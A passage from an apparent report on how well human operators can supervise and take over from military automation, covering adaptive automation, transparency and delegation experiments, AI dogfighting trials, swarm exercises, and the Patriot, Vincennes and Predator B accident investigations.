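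Each false trigger can leave the operator worse off than no help. Suppose she is staring at boat 3 because it has started to drift, and the software classifies her stillness as boredom and gives her the steering of boat 2. She now has to learn boat 2's course and steer it while boat 3 keeps drifting. If this lowers her performance, a performance trigger may cause another change.

In an experiment described in Morrison, either the participants or a computer switched a tracking task to automatic for two minutes at a time, between 3 and 10 times in a 20-minute session. Performance got worse as the number of switches rose, though less so when people controlled the switching themselves. The analysis was preliminary, and people who were struggling may simply have switched more often.

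Designers can make false triggers rarer and less harmful. Afergan (2014) proposes that drone-planning software should adapt only when it is highly confident, and should change only things the operator has no reason to monitor. But a stricter trigger will miss more real cases of overload. The software can also ask for permission before adapting, which prevents surprises but gives an operator who may already be overloaded one more question to answer.

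### Transparency

*Transparency* means showing the operator what the machine is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory developed a model with three levels, which Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) describe in *Humans and Autonomy*. For boat 3, the levels might look like this:

1. *Actions and plans.* The boat is turning left onto a course of 200 degrees.
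2. *Reasoning.* It is turning to avoid a fishing boat.
3. *Predicted outcomes.* It expects to pass 80 metres behind boat 2 in 40 seconds, and it is 70% confident of this.

In principle, the operator can then check each part against what she knows. If she sees that the fishing boat has gone, she knows that the reason for the turn no longer applies.

The Army tested explanations in its RoboLeader studies, in which a software agent supervised several vehicles and reported to a person. In one set of simulations, participants managed a convoy of a drone, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a crewed vehicle while watching for threats all around their own vehicle. The agent suggested a new route when something unexpected happened. Brief explanations of its reasoning made people less likely to follow bad suggestions, but adding unnecessary information hurt their performance. People's gaming experience,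 spatial ability and confidence in controlling their attention also affected how well they worked with the agent, so different operators may work better with different displays.

A 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues tested all three levels. People used several uncrewed vehicles to defend a base and chose between two plans, one of which the software recommended. They completed eight scenarios with the first level of information, eight with the first two, and eight with all three. The evidence in the scenario supported the recommended plan 63% of the time and the other plan the rest of the time.

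With more levels of transparency, people accepted more good recommendations and rejected more bad ones. They did not report a heavier workload or take measurably longer to decide. But each person had only about three chances to reject a bad recommendation at each level, so the experiment only roughly estimates the size of the benefit.

In a follow-up by Stowers and colleagues, the software also displayed its level of uncertainty. This improved people's choices, most clearly when they needed to reject its advice. But in experiments with a small robot accompanying an infantry squad, information about uncertainty brought no clear benefit.

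More information can therefore help people reject bad advice, at least when they are choosing between plans. Its effect on workload depends on what they have to read and when. Barnes and colleagues contrast Mercado's finding with earlier research in which added information increased workload or slowed people down. A line of text about boat 3 may add little work during a quiet transit, but reading explanations from four boats at once could use up the time the operator needs to act.

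Graphical displays can reduce this problem. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Furukawa and Parasuraman in which one display combined separate readings into a visual pattern. People who used it caught significantly more errors than people who saw the readings separately, even though they looked at the display less. A later display that showed what the automation was set to do next helped people predict the automation's behaviour, including in unfamiliar scenarios.

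An operator who has been busy elsewhere also needs to know what she missed. St. John and colleagues tested ways to show this to people monitoring about 50 aircraft in a naval simulation, whose screens went blank for 30 or 120 seconds. A table of recent changes, linked to the map, helped them resume the task. A video replay left them worse off than no aid, perhaps because they had to search the video for the changes. In another study, however, people benefited from a replay at ten times normal speed and from one they could navigate using bookmarks. Based on these findings, a drone display could list what changed before a handover as well as the current readings.

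The main weakness of transparency is that an explanation may rest on the same faulty data as the decision. An autopilot with the wrong weight can display a plan, reasons and a confident prediction that are all based on that weight. In Mercado's experiment, participants could compare the recommendation with alerts about the situation. In a silent failure, operators may have nothing to compare it with, and a detailed explanation might then make them trust the machine more. Designers can reduce this risk by showing readings from an independent sensor alongside the explanation.

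### Delegation with prepared plays

With *delegation*, the operator gives the machine a prepared plan and adjusts it where necessary. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed this idea as Playbook, named after the plays a sports team rehearses. An operator might call up the standard plan for "search this bay", then exclude a shallow area or choose which boats take part. She can give detailed instructions when she has time and leave more to the software when she is busy.

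Barnes and colleagues explain that the operator of the base-defence system in the transparency experiments first chooses a play. Planning software then picks the vehicles and works out their routes. The operator can change the plan or choose an alternative, and software monitors the plan's progress during the mission.

Delegation should help the operator understand a failure because she chose the goal herself. If she ordered a search of a bay and a boat leaves it, she has reason to suspect a problem. This fits the theory that operators lose awareness when the machine makes the choices for them. Delegation should also help her act, since one command such as "all boats hold position" can replace several individual ones.

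In a 2005 series of experiments, a team that included Parasuraman and Miller had people supervise up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. When participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend, they won more often and more quickly with plays. They performed best when they could combine plays with manual control, although this slightly increased their workload. In another experiment, a more flexible interface helped people supervising four robots but not those supervising eight, perhaps because they had no time to use the flexibility.

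Deciding when to delegate also takes effort. In a second experiment by Bailey and colleagues, half the students pressed a button whenever they wanted ten seconds of automatic tracking. The rest received the same periods of automation without choosing them. The students with the button reported a higher workload and did worse at a separate resource-management task. Those who used it more often also tracked less accurately. A play that runs for 20 minutes needs far fewer decisions than a button that gives ten seconds of automation, so this result probably overstates how much delegating would burden drone crews. It still suggests that an operator should be able to delegate a large piece of work at once.

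An operator can also delegate before the mission, when she has time to think. Chen and colleagues report that in 2007 Parasuraman's team recommended software that lets operators set the conditions for automation in advance. For example, a fighter pilot could instruct her uncrewed wingmen to turn away from any missile without asking her. The rule works like an event trigger, but she should be less surprised when it takes effect because she chose it herself.

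Delegation fails mainly when no play fits the situation. Designers write plays for situations they foresee, so in an unforeseen situation the operator may have to control the vehicles by hand, which she has seldom done if plays usually work. A play can also fail without alerting the operator. If a navigation error leads a boat to search the wrong bay, its display may still report that the search is proceeding as she ordered.

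### Which part of a takeover each remedy helps

| Remedy | Noticing the failure | Understanding the situation | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief manual periods | People caught more failures afterwards | Little direct evidence | May preserve manual skill, but these experiments did not measure it |
| Adaptive automation | People noticed more with automation, but the trigger's own effect is doubtful | Mixed results | Can free time, but a badly timed change interrupts her |
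| Transparency | Good displays revealed more errors | The best-supported benefit, unless the data are wrong | Better choices between plans, but no practice in manual control |
| Delegation | Little direct evidence | Should help because the operator chose the goal | Quick commands to several vehicles, if a suitable play exists |

The remedies can complement each other but can also compete for the operator's time. An operator who spends ten minutes steering boat 2 by hand can't also read explanations from the other three boats. Manual periods therefore suit quiet parts of a mission, when a colleague can watch the other boats. Transparency and delegation are easier to use throughout a mission. Adaptive automation is safest when it makes small changes that the operator expects.

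Few of these experiments involved military operators. The pilots who benefited from manual periods were experienced, but Morrison does not describe them as military pilots. In an Israeli study that Barnes and colleagues describe, nine people with combat experience directed a simulated drone using annotated images. They found the images useful but did not have to take over from failing automation. The evidence for delegation is stronger in this respect because trained commanders have also used plays to direct real swarms in field trials.

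None of the experiments followed operators for months, so they can't show whether the benefits last once a remedy becomes routine. An operator who reads every explanation in her first week may ignore them by her tenth, especially if they are nearly always correct. To find out, an armed force could randomly assign operators to work with or without a remedy for six months, then test each with one unannounced failure in a simulator. If the remedy raised detection from 35% to 62%, as the manual periods may have done, the trial would need about 105 operators for an 80% chance of finding the difference.

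## What flight trials and field exercises show

No armed force appears to have published a trial of that kind. But armed forces have flown and driven autonomous systems under human supervision, and researchers recorded workload, gaze or trust for some of the supervisors. Programme offices tend to report other results, such as a completed mission or a flight in which nobody had to intervene. To measure readiness, researchers need to record what a supervisor does after a failure she did not expect.

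### Software that takes over from the pilot

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the crash-avoidance software mentioned earlier, has the strongest flight record, but it takes control from the pilot. According to *Auto GCAS*, an account by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The pilots may be distracted, disoriented or unconscious from high g-forces.

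Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain why this wasn't enough: an unconscious pilot can't respond, a disoriented one may respond wrongly, and false alarms erode trust. Auto GCAS works like this:

1. *Predicting the crash.* The software takes the aircraft's position from GPS and compares its projected path with a digital map of the terrain, as AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, explains.
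2. *Holding off.* It does nothing while the pilot still has time to recover. Two chevrons on the pilot's head-up display move together as the moment approaches.
3. *Taking control.* At the last moment it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
4. *Returning control.* Once the aircraft is safe, the pilot has it back. The pilot can also override the software or switch it off.

The hard part was timing the pull-up. The designers ranked their aims: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision, in that order. A cautious pull-up that ruined an attack would therefore impede the pilot, which they ranked as worse than failing to avoid the collision. To find out how late the pull-up should come, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they felt they had to. They then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

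Lyons and colleagues use the term *nuisance budget* for the time between the point where pilots would no longer mind an automatic recovery and the point where only a maximum-performance recovery clears the ground. A rough formula for the height an aircraft loses while pulling out of a dive shows how small this budget can be:

$$h = \frac{v^2}{(n-1)\,g}\,(1-\cos\gamma)$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\gamma$ the dive angle, $n$ the load in g and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. At 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, a 5-g pull-up uses about 140 metres of height, ignoring the time needed to roll upright. If pilots in this dive would pull up by 340 metres, an automatic recovery above that height would be a nuisance, and one below 140 metres would be too late. The aircraft loses 100 metres every second, so the software has two seconds in which to start the recovery.

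A late trigger also makes the system's saves more credible, because a pilot who hasn't pulled up by the time almost any other pilot would have was probably not going to. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* places the first save in Syria, within months of the system entering service in late 2014. AFRL later counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, most recently in July 2020. Lockheed Martin's undated count is 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

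These saves happened in ordinary service, to pilots who were not expecting them. Kevin Price, an AFRL specialist, says the system has "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" on the F-16 models that first carried it. A count of saves can't confirm that without the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway. The 98% that Lyons and colleagues mention doesn't confirm it either, because it is the share of past accidents that the designers expected the system to prevent.

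Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted Auto GCAS. The pilots' main reason was that the system avoided nuisance activations, though Lyons and colleagues give no rate for these. The pilots also liked the chevrons, the reliability they had seen in testing, and a manoeuvre that matched their own training. Test pilots had unusually good opportunities to see the system work, so a squadron pilot might begin with more doubts. Lyons and colleagues also worry that a pilot could trust the system too much, using the chevrons to fly closer to the ground and relying on the software for rescue. They do not report that anyone did this.

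This handback is easy compared with the ones in earlier sections. The pilot was flying the aircraft seconds before, is sitting at the controls, and gets it back with its wings level and its nose coming up. There is no fault to diagnose and usually no deadline. In one case Lockheed Martin describes, a student pilot passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre, regained consciousness while the software was recovering the aircraft, and added to the software's pull-up. If a pilot is still confused after the handback, the software can step in again.

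The ground is also fixed and mapped. AFRL has developed a version of the system that prevents mid-air collisions too, and demonstrated it in flight in 2017. This version needs the other aircraft's position, and years later it still lacked an encrypted data link suitable for operational use. Automatic rescue is harder when the obstacle is moving, as it was when another vessel approached the drone boat head-on.

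Auto GCAS is therefore good evidence for automatic fallbacks. It offers very little on whether a person can rescue a machine.

### Pilots who watch while AI flies

Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began in 2019, is more relevant to that question. Its developers trained AI to dogfight so that the pilot could do other work. According to Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*, the programme's trust research aimed to find out whether pilots trust the AI or take back the controls.

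Researchers at the University of Iowa studied this in the L-29, a two-seat jet trainer. The AI generated control inputs, and a safety pilot at the stick carried them out. According to *Automating Flight Control*, the researchers recorded the test pilots' bodily responses and where their heads pointed.

*Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), a briefing by an Air Force colonel who was directing operational testing of the F-35 at the time, describes a way to measure pilots' trust in AI. The pilot also commands the mission during a partly automated dogfight, and an eye tracker in the helmet records how the pilot divides attention between the dogfight and the command task. A pilot who keeps checking the flight path presumably trusts the AI less than one who rarely checks it.

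A pilot's gaze can show how much she trusts the AI, but not whether that trust is justified. Suppose she looks at the flight path for 2 seconds in every 20, and an AI error becomes unrecoverable after 5 seconds. She will see the error in time only if it starts during a glance or in the 5 seconds before one, which is 35% of the time. Looking that rarely might be acceptable if the AI almost never errs, but reckless if it errs once a flight. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* reports that an ACE contractor had modelled pilots' trust and planned to compare it with what the AI could actually do.

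The latest results come from *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), which ACE partly funded. Pilots worked on combat tasks during live aerial manoeuvres while autonomous software appeared to fly the aircraft. With an aid that helped them divide their attention, they performed better on their tasks, reported more trust and had a lower workload. These gains apply when the autopilot is working. Smith and Schnell measured gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust, but not how fast a pilot could recover an aircraft from a failing AI.

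A longer test campaign has the same limit. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of flight data from 2021 to 2023 to see how people's trust grew, held steady or declined. They analysed trust as it formed during normal autonomous flight, not how it held up when a person had to take over.

In ACE's best-known flights, AI flew the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, with safety pilots aboard. MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack*, an article on a commercial aviation site, reports more than 60 flights between December 2022 and early 2026, including some in which the X-62A passed within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16. It says the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI. AIAA (2026), the American aerospace engineers' institute, summarises a Defense One report of a further test in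 which AI aboard an experimental fighter evaded a simulated missile.

Sixty flights without a takeover are encouraging, but the rate at which takeovers are needed could still be fairly high. If each flight independently has a probability $p$ of needing a takeover, the chance of 60 flights without one is $(1-p)^{60}$. This is still 5% when $p$ is 4.9%, so the record is compatible with a takeover being needed on about one flight in 20.

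It also contains no takeovers, so it can't show how ready the safety pilots were to take control. They were better placed to do so than an operational pilot would be, because their job was to watch the AI, whereas the pilots in the trust research had a mission to run.

Javorsek wanted the Air Force to count flight hours per *disengagement*, which is when a person switches the autonomy off. Developers of self-driving cars use a similar measure based on miles. The result depends on the supervisor as well as the machine, since the AI will look worse than it is under a nervous pilot and better under a complacent one. To measure operator readiness from this count, researchers would have to replay the flights and judge when a takeover was needed, including when nobody attempted one.

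He also argued that the military was "effectively skipping" the on-the-loop stage, in which people supervise the autonomous system, though he said this was changing. By his account, car developers had spent 20 years on that stage and driven hundreds of millions of miles, while the Air Force had one aircraft for it. He proposed turning whole squadrons of crewed aircraft into test vehicles. Testers do need many flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that an AI makes fewer than one dangerous error in 1,000 hours, they need about 3,000 hours without any.

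### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA's OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme ran the swarm trials described earlier, in which commanders chose plays for groups of robots. The final exercise took place at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commander worked in a cold cinder-block room, wore a virtual-reality headset and could not see the robots directly.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds and classified 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about 32 minutes in 17 hours. Robot failures are likely to coincide with overload more often than chance would predict, because an ambush both disables robots and creates work for the commander.

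The 3.2% is also a rough figure. The researchers estimated workload from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise, using software trained on a different supervisory task. The headset left no room for their eye tracker, so they used a model's average for visual workload. For someone who commands by looking at a virtual map, visual workload may well vary more than any other kind, and an average hides its peaks. The noise meter malfunctioned on every day of data collection.

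Both commanders had helped develop the system and normally used its interface for three to eight hours a week. Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!" That answer is fair for these two people, but a soldier with a week's training might do much worse.

The swarm included virtual robots, which looked much the same to the commander as physical ones but could not get stuck on a kerb. On the main measurement days, it had 81 to 93 physical robots and 30 to 125 virtual ones. Both commanders together ran the team's largest swarm, which had 140 physical and 60 virtual robots.

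The operator also had help from safety spotters, who watched the robots in the field, and from others who swapped the drones' batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes. A planner estimating how many soldiers a swarm needs should count these people as well as the operator.

The commander rarely needed to rescue a robot by hand, because Adams and colleagues' system had a prepared response for most problems:

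| Problem | What the robot did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated enemy disabled a drone | Flew back to the launch area and landed | Walked through the area with a device that revived it |
| A simulated enemy disabled a ground robot | Drove to a "medic" station if the swarm had found one, or else back to the launch area | Gave it a new task if it did not resume the old one |
| A drone's battery ran low | Flew back, and another drone could take over its task | Changed the battery |
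| A task failed | Reported the failure, which the headset announced aloud | Chose whether to assign the task again |

This approach suits robots that cost between $750 and $3,900 each. The commander can lose one and send another, so the group's overall condition matters more to her than why a particular robot failed. A pilot can't treat a large uncrewed fighter as replaceable. The simulated enemy's attacks also caused declared failures, which are easier to handle, because the enemy disabled robots by sending them a signal and the software registered every such loss.

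A swarm can also run into problems even when every robot in it is working properly. Brown (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, studied how vehicles blocked one another from finishing their tasks. Each blocked drone is correctly waiting for a gap, and the commander has to tell from a cluster of motionless icons that the plan has stalled.

Prepared responses can change quickly, too. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a second team at Fort Campbell whose drones had been landing at any clear spot when their batteries ran low. The team decided to send them to a recovery point instead, tested the change in simulation within two hours, and flew it the same day with more than 70 drones. This made the field crew's work easier, but an operator who knew only the old behaviour would have looked for a missing drone in the wrong place.

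Whether 100 robots is too many depends on what they are doing. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), pilots supervised up to 24 delivery drones, and their estimated workload never came near the overload threshold. It fell from one routine task to the next, so boredom may be a greater danger than overload in that job. Swarm size also changes during a mission as robots drop out and return, and *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) is an early laboratory study of this.

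### Uncrewed wingmen and Army robots in 2026

The Air Force does not appear to have published workload scores or intervention rates from flights of its uncrewed wingmen. The October 2026 flight paired one F-22 pilot with one YFQ-44A, far fewer than the three to eight aircraft per pilot in past proposals. Of the three conditions for a successful takeover, the flight provides evidence about the transfer of control, but almost none about whether the pilot would understand a failure during a fight.

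In an experiment, fighter pilots worked with several drone wingmen in simulated missions, and one of the drones was unreliable. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports that the unreliable drone raised the pilots' workload but did not make them distrust the others. Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, cautioned that a single study needs replication.

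If one drone misbehaves because of a broken sensor, it is reasonable for the operator to keep trusting the others. But if all the drones run the same software, a strange turn by one may mean the rest have the same fault, and the operator should trust them less. An operator who sees each aircraft as a separate teammate could miss this.

The Army's trials are at an earlier stage. In Project Sandhills 2.0, an exercise at Fort Bragg in August 2026, soldiers tested uncrewed systems for breaching obstacles. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the exercise combined drone swarms, autonomous trucks, mine detection and robots that carried breaching equipment. Soldiers flew small Bumblebee V2 drones and planned their routes. An anti-drone turret needed its operator's authorisation before it could act.

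The soldiers and the companies involved collected feedback to guide later designs. This feedback can reveal awkward controls or confusing displays, but it can't establish how often soldiers had to intervene or how many vehicles each could handle. The Army does not seem to have released figures for either.

A more demanding test may come in early 2027, when the Army plans to assess prototypes designed to breach minefields under enemy fire, with operators out of sight of the machines. It picked four companies to build them in July 2026. A stalled breaching vehicle blocks the lane for everyone behind it, so it would be useful to record how long its operator takes to get it moving or send another.

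### Jamming, fatigue, quiet and surprise

Real vehicles make a trial more realistic, but testers still choose the conditions. OFFSET's designers assumed that the commander would have a fast, reliable link, but robots lost contact when buildings blocked the signal, and network failures disrupted some shifts. Jamming could be worse than these dropouts, because an enemy could cut off half the swarm at once, at the worst moment, and keep it cut off. Even Auto GCAS relies on GPS, so interference with satellite signals might weaken it.

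At Fort Campbell, the team worked seven days a week, averaging 13.5 hours a day at the site, and the commanders rated their fatigue at around 50 out of 100 in some shifts. That fatigue makes OFFSET more realistic than most laboratory work, but the exercise lasted under three weeks, the commanders took turns, and no shift ran beyond three and a half hours.

Long quiet periods are rare in trials, because range time is expensive and visitors want to see the systems in action. When DARPA's guests visited Fort Campbell, the team aimed to launch every working robot at once and keep activity high for the first half hour. These exercises therefore offer no real counterpart to the laboratory findings on distraction over four quiet hours.

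Surprise is the hardest condition to reproduce safely. A safety pilot knows that the AI is experimental and may be waiting for its first mistake, while a squadron pilot in her third year with the same AI wingman isn't expecting one. Auto GCAS did work when pilots were really surprised, because it didn't need them to do anything.

Researchers could use the L-29 arrangement to make the AI's commands go wrong without warning and time how long the test pilot takes to object. The safety pilot would decline to carry out any dangerous command. If 24 out of 30 pilots caught the fault in time, the true rate would probably lie between about 63% and 90%. Narrowing that range would take many more pilots, since each can be surprised only once.

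## What combat and accident investigations found

Combat and accidents produce surprises that testers can't safely stage. Investigators can often establish afterwards who had control, what the display showed and how long the operator had to act. The best-documented cases involve an air defence system, two warships and a drone. The machine was wrong in some of these cases but did exactly what people had told it to do in others.

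### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects, its computer classifies them, and a small crew in a van supervises. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The crew are in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, where Patriot fires unless they stop it.

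On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, gives this sequence:

1. The Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun to descend towards its base.
2. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the crew's display showed it coming straight at them.
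3. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically. No answer came.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the Army should have narrowed them to the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF equipment also had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. The aircrew therefore had no reason to use the procedure for aircraft without IFF. A second, unencrypted IFF code might have identified the aircraft if the fault had not affected it too, but the battery had not loaded those codes.

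The missing IFF reply probably seemed to confirm the symbol, but it was not independent evidence, because Patriot's computer already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for classifying an object as a missile.

The crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through another battery. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that software was running it. In its summary, the ministry writes that the crew launched the missile but does not give the operating mode. In either mode, the crew would have based their decision on the same wrong symbol.

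Accounts disagree about how long the crew had. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting weapons to their users, gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The drone boat operator in the earlier calculation needed 20 seconds to understand the situation and decide, so a crew as fast as she was could have decided within a minute but not within 10 seconds.

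The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would not have looked safe at the time. FlightGlobal reports that the newly trained crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks and fired when the aircraft was 25 kilometres away. A real missile flying at twice the speed of sound would cover that distance in about 40 seconds. The Army had also trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

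### An order that fired a missile

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted targets checked again before Patriot fired. Hawley explains that units put their launchers on standby but left their computers in automatic mode. No missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries told their command centre a missile was incoming. The battalion's tactical director then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor struck a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant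 Nathan White.

The standby arrangement was meant to restore human control, but a single order both prepared a launcher and released it to fire, so operators had no separate command for approving an engagement. To use that order safely, the tactical director had to remember, under pressure, which mode several distant batteries were in. The Army later added Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). This removes the ambiguity, but a crew can still approve an engagement with the wrong target.

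An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers this an example of hindsight bias. To abort in time, the director would have had to notice a launch he had not intended, conclude that the track was false and give a new order while the interceptor was in flight. According to the public summary of the military investigation, soldiers had violated launch procedures. The summary gave no details, so it is hard to tell from public evidence how much the violations affected the outcome.

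After the second shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its specific permission before firing, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Patriot units shot down no more friendly aircraft in that campaign, but they also had no more Iraqi missiles to intercept, so the campaign doesn't show whether they could have stopped one in time under the new rule.

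### Why the crews trusted Patriot

The Defense Science Board (2005) identified three shortfalls behind the accidents. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems had performed badly, as they had in many earlier exercises. The different air defence systems did not share a common picture, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq it faced only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

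Patriot's apparent error rate depends on what one counts. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US units, of which two, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Patriot shot down about one aircraft per 20,000 coalition sorties. Neither rate would have helped a crew judge how far to trust the symbol in front of them. Of the ten targets US units fired on that were classified as ballistic missiles, nine were classified correctly, while the only one classified as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. These numbers are tiny, but they fit Hawley's advice that trust in automation should depend on the situation.

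Mistrusting an automated system can also be dangerous. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that hit a US barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that a timing error in the battery's computer had grown during long continuous operation. Technicians knew of the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. In 2003, by contrast, none of the nine missiles that Patriot engaged caused any damage. A crew who hesitated over every track might have spared the two aircraft but let one of those missiles through.

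Hawley traces the crews' trust to Patriot's design. Engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for defending against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and tracks are much easier to misclassify. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews against using the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for semi-automatic control, so crews used the automatic mode against Scuds in 1991. The mode's apparent success persuaded the Army to rely on it.

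After the 2003 shootdowns, Hawley's team gave two main explanations:

- *Undisciplined automation.* Patriot's operators got the leftovers that Bainbridge described, and its designers did little to check whether people could do them.
- *Automation misuse.* Crews relied on Patriot more than its record justified. Earlier tests had revealed classification errors, but this information did not reach their training.

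Training made crews' reliance on automation worse. The Army's board criticised the training for concentrating on rote drills instead of judgement. Crews could be good at setting up the equipment and following procedures without knowing how to question a track. The Army also routinely reassigned people before they became experts. In Hawley's view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever its official mode.

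In 1992, Hawley warned the Army about automatic operation in an unpublished paper. In 2003 or soon afterwards, a technical specialist on the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. This is unusually good evidence because a forecast made before an accident avoids hindsight. But the Army Research Laboratory didn't release a version of the paper until 2005, and readers of that version can't tell how specific the original warning was. Hawley also says that specialists can predict the kinds of errors people will make much better than how many they will make or when.

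A 2006 Army test of new Patriot software, written partly to correct the faults exposed in Iraq, adds to his case. According to Hawley's 2007 review, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still all too frequent during the test. Nobody had selected this test because it ended badly, so it suggests that the two wartime accidents were not just bad luck. However, the crews had missed their training objectives beforehand, so the results can't separate the effects of poor design from those of poor preparation.

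### USS Vincennes: correct data, wrong reading

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system could track targets and run much of an engagement automatically. Unlike Patriot in 2003, Aegis supplied correct data about the aircraft's movement. Ding recounts that the data showed the airliner climbing, but the crew, who had mistaken it for an Iranian F-14 fighter, reported that it was descending towards the ship. They decided to fire about four minutes after the airliner appeared on the radar.

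Investigators and later researchers have offered several explanations for the misreading:

- *No climb indicator.* Aegis displayed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. An operator had to compare readings taken at different times, in her head or on paper. If she read 9,000 feet and then looked at something else for 20 seconds, she needed to remember that number to make sense of the next one.
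- *A changed track number.* Another US ship had given the airliner a different number, and Aegis may have adopted it automatically. The airliner's old number then went to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. A crew member who asked about the old number would have received correct data about the wrong aircraft.
- *Range read as altitude.* The distance to an approaching aircraft keeps falling. Somebody who mistook that number for altitude would conclude that the aircraft was descending.
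- *Expectation.* The crew expected an attack and may have fitted the evidence to it. The official investigation favoured this explanation, while later researchers put more weight on information overload and awkward displays.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A climb indicator would help an operator who confused range with altitude or forgot an earlier reading. But if the track number had changed, the indicator would have correctly shown the descent of the aircraft that was landing, which might have made the crew even more confident. To prevent that error, the display needed to alert them to the new number.

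Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor that developed Aegis, had served on ships with earlier versions of the system. In the 1970s, he argued unsuccessfully for a climb indicator. His account supports the view that designers could have foreseen the problem, though he was recalling events long after the shootdown.

The Vincennes shootdown also shows a limit of the Defense Science Board's recommendation to give Patriot operators more control. The cruiser's crew already had the final say, and they acted against what the sensors showed. More human control reduces errors only when operators can judge the situation better than the machine, which depends on their display, their training and the time available.

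### A fuel lever over Arizona

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B border-patrol aircraft belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after a handover between two consoles whose settings did not match. The military flies the same type of aircraft under the name MQ-9 Reaper.

The drone's ground station had two almost identical consoles, and either could fly the aircraft. According to FlightGlobal, a pilot normally flew from one while a payload operator ran the camera from the other. The lever that controlled the engine's fuel on the pilot's console adjusted the camera's iris on the camera console, so a lever position suitable for filming could cut off the fuel when that console took over the flying.

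Before take-off, the first console could not establish a link with the aircraft, so a technician swapped the main processor cards between the consoles. *Aviation Accident Summary CHI06MA121* reports that the operators had bought very few spare parts.

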